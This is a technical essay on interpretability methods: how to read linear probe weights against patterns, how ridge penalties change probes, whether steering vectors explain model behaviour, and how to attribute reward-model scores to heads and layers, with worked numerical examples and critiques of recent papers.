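w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

The covariance is between the activation and the target, and the variance is the activation's. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has variance 1. One component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, so its weight is 0.25. Another has variance 0.000001 and no real relation to the target. By chance, its covariance with the target in the sample will typically be about 0.001/√8000, or 0.000011. Dividing that by 0.000001 gives a weight of about 11, which is about 45 times the weight on the useful component.

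The quiet component now holds more than 99.9% of the probe's squared weight, but it typically changes the score by only 0.011, compared with 0.5 for the useful component. A small penalty of λ = 80 adds 0.01 to the denominators of both weights. The useful component's weight falls only from 0.25 to 0.249, while the quiet component's spurious weight falls from 11 to 0.001.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by running interchange interventions on Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes for birth year at layer 8, using the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They then copied the component of one person's activation along the probe's weight vector into a run on another person's name. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the decade it predicts should change to the first person's. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the predicted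 decade and the first person's.

The other network was a four-layer transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and the probes read those probabilities. Here the intervention loss measures how far the transformer's next-symbol probabilities are from the correct ones, so the two networks' losses are on different scales.

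| Network and direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to causally trained direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama, causally trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Small network, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small network, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
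| Small network, causally trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

(Distributed Alignment Search found the causally trained directions.)

For birth year, the probe without a penalty fits its training data best, but its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. A ridge penalty roughly halves the loss and brings the probe close to the causally trained direction. Control is still partial, since a loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention.

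A test on held-out data would have exposed the bad Llama probe, whose error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small network, the same test would have selected the wrong probe. The probe without a penalty had an error of 0.00043 on held-out sequences, compared with 0.0049 for ridge, but steering along its weights still had almost no effect. The relation it found between the quiet directions and the target therefore holds on new data, even though the network doesn't use it. Emneby and colleagues leave open where that relation comes from. It can't be the sampling noise in their derivation, because their main experiment on this network included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

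### What the penalty repairs

Emneby and colleagues show convincingly that an unpenalised weight vector can be a poor guide to what the network uses. But the network may still use some of what the probe's score depends on. In the small network, one direction, with variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, holds 91.5% of the squared weight. Swapping activations along the weight vector therefore mostly changes that direction, even if most of the variation in the score comes from other directions.

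Converting the filter into a pattern removes this problem. In the numerical example, multiplying the weights, 0.25 and 11, by the variances, 4 and 0.000001, gives a pattern of 1 and 0.00001, so the quiet component almost vanishes. Emneby and colleagues didn't intervene along the pattern of their unpenalised probe, but their formula shows how the pattern relates to ridge. As the penalty λ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less and the weights become closer to proportional to the covariances, which are the pattern.

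In the first example, the ridge penalty changes the ratio of the weights on x₁ and x₂. With plenty of data and c = λ/n, the weights are proportional to (1 + c, −1).

| c | Direction of the weights | Share of the score's variance due to s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, −1) | 100% |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 80% |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 55% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 50% |

This helps reconcile the ridge results with Haufe and colleagues, who insist that regularisation does not make weights interpretable. In their simulation, the same kind of penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, while converting the weights gave a correlation of 0.96 or more.

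Components with very high variance can distort the pattern, so it is not always the best direction for an intervention. The largest principal component in the Llama experiment has a variance of 25,570. Even if it were unrelated to birth year, its covariance with birth year in a sample of 8,000 would typically be about 1.8 by chance, which is more than the covariance of 1 for the useful component in the numerical example. Dividing by the variance suppresses such components, and a very large λ undoes this. That is probably why the Llama probes moved closer to the causally trained direction as λ grew, and then away from it again.

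Fel and colleagues found a similar middle ground in an image network. They trained classifiers on photographs of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird, and penalised them for relying on a "background" direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 61 to 63% when that direction came from least squares, and above 94% when it came from the difference in averages. Directions that gave somewhat more importance to variance worked about as well, but performance fell again as the direction approached the largest principal component.

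The first example shows why the filter fails here. A classifier with weights (1, 1) is at right angles to the filter (1, −1), so a penalty along the filter would be zero, even though the classifier's score, x₁ + x₂ = s + 2n, depends on s. The score is independent of s only if the weights are at right angles to the pattern (1, 0).

### Limits of the evidence

The formula applies to regression probes for numerical targets, but most probes are logistic classifiers. Emneby and colleagues studied only one language model and one small transformer. They tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They fitted each probe without causal data, so it is informative that one came within 30 degrees of the causally trained direction. But a researcher who can't intervene can't choose λ by intervention loss, and in the small network, choosing by held-out accuracy would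 have favoured the inert probe. *RAPTOR*, which fits ridge-penalised logistic probes partly to obtain steering vectors, chooses λ by held-out accuracy.

Emneby and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the heavily weighted components are inert. They searched for a useful direction among combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised Llama probe, and found none. But those components hold only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, and the test doesn't cover the rest.

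Ridge also depends on the units of the activations. Suppose we multiply x₂ by 10, which leaves the available information unchanged. The readout now needs only a tenth of the weight on x₂, so the penalty on it is a hundred times weaker. With c = 1, the readout in the original coordinates goes from (2, −1) to (1.01, −1), almost the unpenalised filter. Rotating the coordinates, by contrast, would make no difference, as Yao and colleagues explain. A ridge penalty therefore assumes that equal distances in activation space are comparable, and the probe's accuracy can't confirm this.

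### A rule for reading weights

It is safest to use the weights to compute scores and the pattern to describe how the concept appears in the activations. Interpreting individual weights is reasonable only when each coordinate has a known meaning, the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated, and their units are comparable. A reward head's weights are a partial exception because the model itself uses them to compute the score, but they still don't show what each activation represents.

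Anyone who wants to use a probe's weights as a direction in the model should penalise large weights, check that the direction hardly changes when they refit the probe on other examples, and measure how much the activations vary along it. Almost no variance is a warning sign, even when the probe is accurate. Finally, they have to test the direction with an intervention.

The pattern also has limits. If the readout is inaccurate, the noise in its score will also appear in the pattern. Even if the readout is perfect, the pattern includes everything correlated with the concept in that dataset. In the earlier example of newspaper and forum reviews, the pattern for sentiment would include formality. The network also may not use the activations in which the concept appears most strongly.

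## Does a steering vector that works explain the behaviour it changes?

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages. A researcher runs the model on texts that show a concept and on contrasting texts that don't, and records the activation vectors at one layer. If μ₁ is the average vector for the first group and μ₀ the average for the second, the steering vector is

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

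Suppose two favourable reviews have activation vectors (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two hostile reviews have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the steering vector, which is their difference, is v = (3, 1). To steer the model, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with h + αv during a run, where α sets the strength of the change and a negative α reverses its direction. With α = 1, the hostile reviews move to (4, 1) and (4, 3), which have the same average as the favourable reviews.

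If the model then writes more favourable text, this shows directly that adding αv changes the output. The evidence is causal, so it avoids the objection that a probe finds only a correlation. It explains why the steered text differs from the unsteered text, but does not by itself show that v is the model's representation of sentiment. It explains the model's ordinary behaviour only if ordinary runs also depend on how far h lies along v, and it explains that behaviour in terms of sentiment only if sentiment is what v carries.

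### The best probe is not the best push

If one direction represented a concept for all purposes, the direction that detects the concept best should also change it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher can vary. When λ is small, the direction is close to a discriminant, which gives less weight to activations that vary widely among texts of the same class. When λ is very large, it is the mean difference. (The two ends correspond to the filter and the pattern of the previous section.)

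For example, suppose Δμ = (3, 1) and the variances within each class are 9 and 1, with no correlation. The discriminant is proportional to (3/9, 1/1), or (1, 3). The class averages are 1.41 standard deviations apart when scored along the discriminant, but only 1.10 apart when scored along the mean difference. Adding λ = 5, the average of the two variances, to each variance gives the direction (9, 7), which lies between the discriminant and the mean difference.

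Stronger steering changes both the target behaviour and unrelated behaviour more, so a fair comparison of steering directions has to hold the side effects constant. Sadeghi and Becker steered the model on neutral sentences, measured how much its next-token probabilities changed, and compared directions at strengths that changed them by the same amount.

They did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, detection was best when λ was near the average within-class variance, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUC was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance.

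The gap matters most for truthfulness, where the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. When the probing and steering texts matched, this gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third, so it probably had more to do with the texts than with sentiment.

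A sweep over ten layers gave the expected pattern in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, but the criterion was fairly lenient. For each task, Sadeghi and Becker took all the directions within one standard error of the best. They counted a success if the steering range lay "at or beyond" the probing range on the way to the mean difference, so a tie would pass. The sweep therefore shows that the best steering directions almost never lie closer to the discriminant than the best probing directions do. The six main combinations are better evidence that the two best directions differ. Sadeghi and Becker also computed every direction from the formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes fitted in other ways.

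Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a way to see why a good probe can be a weak push. For a small push v, the change in the total probability of the tokens that express a concept is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each token's output score changes when each activation changes slightly, so Jv lists the changes in all the scores. The list r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the model's current probability for it.

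The first factor, capacity, measures how much v changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so steering has little effect on words that are already very unlikely in the context. The third, alignment, measures whether the changes favour the concept's tokens over others.

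In tests on four models and 50 concepts, mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes of the same length. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to directions that the rest of the network responds to strongly, the median steering effect rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Much of an ordinary probe's length therefore lies along directions that help with detection but barely affect the output.

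Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to find a similar division inside one truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. Some features mattered to the probe, some to the model's output and some to both. Removing the features that mattered to both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equally large set that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

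A direction's success in one role is therefore poor evidence for its success in the other. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which allows the two directions to differ.

### Vectors that the later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) raise a more basic objection. They argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't single out one steering vector. Adding a small αv to the activation h changes the output scores by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to h. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the later layers depend on h only through 2h₁ − h₂. Steering with (2, 0), (3, 2) or (12, 20) raises this quantity by 4, so no test of the output could establish which of the three is the model's own vector for the concept.

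The algebra is correct, but it needs a v₀ that has no effect on the later layers' output. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every component of the activation vector. Since vocabularies are much larger than activation vectors, the shape of J doesn't guarantee that such a v₀ exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that J has a low "effective rank", but this only means that most directions have small effects, not that they have none.

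J also changes with the prompt. If the later layers respond only to h₁ on one prompt and only to h₂ on another, they ignore a different direction on each prompt and no direction on both. The proof assumes that they ignore v₀ on every prompt. Shafran and Geva measured the sensitivity directly and found it concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, but these directions varied with the context. Real networks therefore seem to have only an approximate null space, which differs from one input to another.

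Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space differently, by counting the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B they found about 60 such directions out of 4,096. But 200 activation vectors can't vary along more than 199 directions. More importantly, a direction along which activations hardly vary can still have a large effect when someone pushes along it, as with the dormant pathways in an earlier section. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

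Their main experiment used random vectors that were perpendicular to v but not necessarily in the null space. They steered two models towards five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness, first with v and then with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one. Classifiers scored the resulting text. With ten random vectors per trait, the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation) averaged between 0.06 and 0.19, below the 0.2 that the researchers treat as negligible.

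A small difference between two steered outputs means little unless both differ clearly from the unsteered output, because steering that has no effect would also produce a small difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot classifier scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3, but report no effect size for steered against unsteered text.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the effects may have been weak. They replaced v with the first principal component of the activations, and d stayed below 0.27 for every model and trait, even for a pair of sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54. A principal component has no natural sign, so its reverse would have been an equally valid choice. If the component strongly affected a trait, one of the two versions should have steered the text the wrong way. The ten small differences are easier to explain if neither vector changed the scores much.

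They do report the missing baseline for the raw output scores. This time the perpendicular vector was as long as v. Each figure is a distance between two lists of next-token scores.

| Model and trait | Effect of steering with v | Effect of adding the perpendicular vector to v | Effect of replacing v with a random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 101 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 |
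| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 86 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 |

If the perpendicular vector had no effect on the later layers, the middle column would be close to zero. Over all ten combinations, it was between 54% and 105% of the effect of steering itself. It was always smaller than the last column, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but this would be true of almost any vector. Replacing v removes one effect and adds another, and if the two are unrelated, their sizes combine according to Pythagoras' theorem. For Qwen and truthfulness, √(113² + 118²) is 163, very close to the observed 166. The perpendicular vector seems to have acted like any other random vector of the same size.

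*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) splits each steering vector into a part along the difference vector for the particular input and a part perpendicular to it. It reports that the concept appeared in the output at a lower steering strength when the perpendicular part was larger.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because an average effect can't identify a unique vector. Braun (2025) made vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The vectors' cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that vectors with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 can act through largely the same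 later components. But on individual inputs, the effects of Braun's vectors were often only loosely related, and for some pairs negatively related, so a test that compares inputs one by one may tell two vectors apart.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can also backfire on some inputs even when it works on average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined this in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait under study. They steered with the mean difference between activations at the two answers, using seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the output score of the trait's answer minus that of the other. The slope of this score difference against strength is the steerability. An average slope of 1 could mean that every input has a slope of 1, or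 that half have a slope of 3 and the rest −1.

In several of the 40 datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Many vectors worked better when the trait's answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or when it was labelled A rather than B. This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the formats when they made the vectors, which should have cancelled the letters out of the average. Balancing can't make the model equally easy to push towards each answer. The favoured letter also differed between datasets, so no single correction would have removed the bias.

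Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict these failures, using 36 similar datasets and Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50% between datasets. One predictor was how closely the activation differences from individual prompt pairs agree with their average. For example, if two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. Differences of (2, 5) and (2, −5) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.37. Both datasets produce the same steering vector, but in the second it describes neither pair well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

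The other predictor was how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector. In datasets that were hard to steer, the classes overlapped along the mean difference, but a discriminant still separated them completely. This looks like another case of a concept that is easy to read but hard to change. However, Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activation vectors used to fit the discriminant. With so few vectors, a linear readout could separate them under almost any labels.

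Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The predictors fit this account, but they would fit equally well if a dataset grouped several behaviours, each with its own direction, under one name.

Shafran and Geva found related failures in newer models. In their formula, the capacity and responsiveness factors can't be negative, so a steering vector that suppresses the concept it is meant to promote must have negative alignment in that context. They found that the direction that best promotes a concept varies substantially between contexts, so a fixed vector can promote the concept in one context and suppress it in another. They also found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%, so a vector's effect depends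 heavily on what the prompt had already made likely.

A vector that reliably changes behaviour may still be named after the wrong concept. Sadeghi and Becker made a vector for "unknown" from factual questions. They took the average activation for questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and subtracted the average for questions it answered correctly at least once. Steering along this vector made the three models say "I don't know" more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer. A random direction with the same side effects added only 1 to 9 points on the questions with varied wrong answers.

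This vector mostly separates declining from answering, rather than representing the model's own ignorance, because the model had already declined to answer 68 to 92% of the "unknown" questions before any steering. Sadeghi and Becker point this out, but they did not test a vector made only from wrong answers, which would be the most helpful comparison. Steering also did little to bring out the right answer on questions that the model had missed at first but answered correctly in another attempt. It corrected between 3 and 11% of those answers, compared with 6 to 9% for a random direction.

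### Tracing the push to the output

Researchers can learn more from a steering vector by following its effect through the remaining layers. A simple tool for this is the logit lens, which skips those layers and applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate activation vector.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how often the logit lens gave the right answer for 24 families of concepts, such as the continent a country belongs to. Its best accuracy at any layer predicted how strongly a mean-difference vector could steer the concept, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small nonlinear network could recover more than 70% of the answers from the activations, but the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect. Billa's vectors seem to work where they push fairly directly on the output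 tokens. Billa also measured success by the rise in one target token's probability, which would favour such vectors.

Steering can't always work this way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite gap, in which vectors induce a task at layers where the logit lens can't decode the answer.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They kept the model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning, rather than a mean difference, to find a vector that made the model solve more problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the performance gap between the original model and a fully trained one. A behavioural test would support calling it a reasoning vector.

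No layers follow the last one, so a vector added there can only make some tokens more likely than others. Its strongest effect was on "To" as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the vector's effect was smaller.

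The vector mainly changes the opening word, and the unsteered model can do most of the rest. This is a much better explanation than "the vector represents reasoning", because it identifies what the improvement depends on and predicts that a change to the prompt will have most of the same effect. It doesn't explain why solutions that begin with "To" are more often correct.

A vector added one layer earlier improved accuracy further and worked differently. When Sinii and colleagues added it after that layer's attention step, more than half its gain remained, so most of the effect came from the feed-forward and output steps. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in computer code.

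At two middle layers, new vectors trained to be at right angles to the original ones did not perform as well. Two cases can't settle whether the original direction is the only one that works, but they are evidence against the idea that almost any perpendicular direction will work.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

A model may give the desired answer because steering changed information it uses to compute the answer, or because steering pushed it towards that answer regardless. Suppose a model is tracking whether a switch is on. If steering changes "on" to "off" inside the model, it should answer "on" when the next instruction is to flip the switch and "off" when the instruction is to leave it alone. Steering that only pushes the model towards the word "on" would produce "on" in both cases.

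In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write down the state of a small system after each of a series of moves. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the model's activations, without changing the written text, and checked the next state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equally complex random edits. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match the new move.

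They then tried a function vector, a kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the first version of the task, it produced the target state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for the edit. But the two methods changed the activations in different ways, which the outputs alone would not have shown: the changes had a cosine of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit.

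Ordinary language tasks have no hidden bit with a known rule, so Shih and colleagues used a less demanding test for them. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled. They compared several ways to restore the correct answer for a new word. The table shows each method's gain as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the last position, from one layer to the end of the network.

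| Change made at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add other directions of the same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of that difference, it had almost no effect. Steering along this direction changes the answer only when it moves h far beyond the range in which the prompts differ, so the effect can't explain why the model normally succeeds on correct prompts and fails on shuffled ones. In Qwen, three comparison directions, including a function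 vector for another task, worked at least as well as this one, so it is doubtful that the effect there is even specific to the task.

The failure of the copied activation is weaker evidence. The copy changed only the last position, and later attention steps could still draw on the shuffled examples. A representation of the task might also be spread over several positions or form at a later layer. At this stage, Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it.

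Two further checks suggest that steering pushes the model's output rather than changing its internal state. Subtracting the vector only a few layers after it was added removed the effect, though some of the effect should have remained if the vector had set up a lasting representation of the task. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse.

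The edit to the hidden bit is much stronger evidence of what the model computes from, because the researchers knew in advance how each next move should affect the edited value. For sentiment or truthfulness, they would first have to work out what else ought to change. For instance, a vector that altered how a model represents a review's sentiment should change the warmth of its wording, the star rating it predicts, and its answer when asked whether the reviewer would come back.

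## What does a linear head explain about a reward model's score?

A reward model scores the answers that a language model writes during training, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's output step with a reward head. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone has marked one answer as better. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the standard objective, the Bradley–Terry loss:

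loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ the score of the other, and σ(r₁ − r₂) is the model's probability that a person prefers the first. Scores of 5 and 2 give a probability of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. Scores of 1,005 and 1,002 give the same loss.

The loss therefore fixes only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) points out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change how well the model fits the data. So a score of 5 for a recipe and 2 for legal advice doesn't mean that the recipe is the better answer. With a linear head, the difference is w·(h₁ − h₂), so the constant b cancels, along with everything in the activations that the two answers share. The head can explain why one answer scored higher than another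 to the same prompt, but the training data can't support an explanation of why an answer scored 5.

The constants don't affect the language model that developers train with these scores, but the scale does. Under the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, if one answer scores 3 points above another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 20. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but raises that factor to about 400.

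The reward model is built to compute its score from the activations in h with this linear readout, but the readout doesn't explain what those activations represent or how the earlier layers computed them.

### Splitting the score among the layers

The residual stream offers an apparent way into the lower layers. The final activation vector is the embedding e plus the updates u₁ to uₙ from all the attention and feed-forward steps, so the score splits into one term for each:

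r = w·e + w·u₁ + … + w·uₙ + b.

Suppose a two-layer network has w = (2, −1), b = 0 and an embedding of (1, 0). Layer 1 always adds (0, 1). If the second number in the stream is positive, layer 2 adds twice that number to the first.

| Component | Update | Contribution | Score if we remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
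| Total | (3, 1) | 5 | |

The contributions add up exactly to the score of 5. Layer 1's contribution is −1, which suggests that removing it would raise the score to 6, but removing it lowers the score to 2. This happens because layer 2 uses layer 1's output, and the split counts layer 1's effect through layer 2 as part of layer 2's contribution.

If every layer were linear, multiplying the layers' matrices together would correct for this on every input. Real layers aren't linear, so the correction depends on the input. With an embedding of (1, −1), layer 2 adds nothing whether or not layer 1 runs, so removing layer 1 raises the score by 1, the change expected from its contribution.

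A smaller complication is that most current models rescale the residual stream just before the head, dividing it by the typical size of its entries. Splitting the score into contributions from each component is exact only if we hold that divisor fixed, but removing any component would change the divisor.

### Contributions and patching effects

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that computes this split, and applies it to two open 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork has an ordinary head, while ArmoRM combines 19 separately named scores. Nadaf examined 200 pairs of answers for each of three qualities (helpfulness, safety and correctness). For both models and every quality, the last feed-forward step was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 pairs. When Nadaf applied Skywork's head to the activation vectors of earlier layers, the score gap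 between the two answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.

Nadaf tested whether Skywork forms its preferences in the last few layers, as the contributions suggest, with interchange interventions, or patching. Patching here meant copying one component's output at a time from the run on the worse answer into the run on the better one and recording the change in score. If contributions were a good guide to causes, ranking the 64 components by contribution would give a similar order to ranking them by patching effect.

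| Quality | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward step had the largest contribution (5.60) and the first had the largest patching effect (30.31). The late steps with the largest contributions had patching effects near zero.

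As Nadaf acknowledges, each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, the first pair for that quality, so the six results can't show how large the disagreement typically is. The low p-values for some of them apply only to the 64 components of a single pair.

Nadaf attributes the weak effect of patching late steps to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for whatever the patch removes. Redundancy can't explain a weak effect at the last step, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. Replacing that step's output at the final position should change the score by roughly the difference between the two answers' contributions, so the effect should be near zero only if those contributions are nearly equal.

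A more likely cause is that the two answers have different lengths. The software copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the worse answer is shorter, the final position of the better answer keeps its own activations. The head reads only that position, so patching the last step has no effect. If the worse answer is longer, the final position receives an activation from the middle of the worse answer.

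The large effect of the first step is also hard to interpret. The two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 points on average, so a patch that only made the better answer look like the worse one would lower the score by about that much, not by 30. Copying the first layer's output from a different text probably scrambles the words, so the drop shows that the model depends on its early layers to process the text, but it doesn't show what made one answer better.

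Nadaf's general warning is still right regardless of these measurements, because a contribution can have the wrong sign, as it does in the two-layer network. The *reward-lens* documentation recommends exploring with contributions and confirming important claims by patching. The patching would be much easier to trust if it used pairs of equal length that differ in a word or two.

### A straight line that the head guarantees

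Nadaf also looked for concepts in Skywork's scores. For each of six concepts, the library computes a mean-difference vector v and scales it to length one. Nadaf measured the cosine between v and the head's weights w, then added αv to the activations for α between −2 and 2 and recorded how the score changed.

| Concept | Cosine with w | Change in score per unit of α | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
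| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score changed along clean straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong signal that the model represents agreement, for example, as a linear direction. But by default the library adds the vector at the final layer and the final position, where only the rescaling separates it from the head. Ignoring the rescaling,

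w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v) = α‖w‖ × cosine.

This is a straight line in α for any vector, even a random one, and its slope is the cosine times a constant. The formula predicts the nearly constant ratio in the last column. The rescaling may account for the small differences, since it also weights the coordinates unequally. The experiment therefore repeats the cosine measurement in different units. Learning how Skywork represents agreement would require adding the vector many layers earlier, so that the later layers could process it.

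Judging by the cosines, confidence and hedging seem to raise the score by about the same amount, which is a problem because they are close to opposites. The vectors may share something other than the named concepts, such as the quality of the writing in the positive examples.

### Heads with named objectives

Another approach is to name the parts of the score from the start. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) imagine a reward model whose score is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Anyone who could see that split would know what was wrong and could correct it.

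Their model, ArmoRM, has 19 linear readouts instead of one. They froze a trained reward model and fitted each readout by linear regression to ratings of a named quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. These readouts are therefore linear probes that have become part of the model. A second network, the gate, looks at the prompt and gives each objective a weight gᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the final score is

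R = Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity),

where rᵢ is the predicted rating on objective i, and λᵢ sets a penalty for verbosity.

Suppose there are only two objectives and the penalty is already included. One answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. On a maths question, the gate might assign weights of 0.9 to helpfulness and 0.1 to safety, so the first answer wins by 0.84 to 0.53. On a question about poisons, it might assign 0.2 and 0.8, so the second wins by 0.74 to 0.42. This breakdown is more useful than a single score because a reader can see that safety decided the second case and work out which weights would have reversed it.

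Using named features didn't reduce ArmoRM's accuracy. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size.

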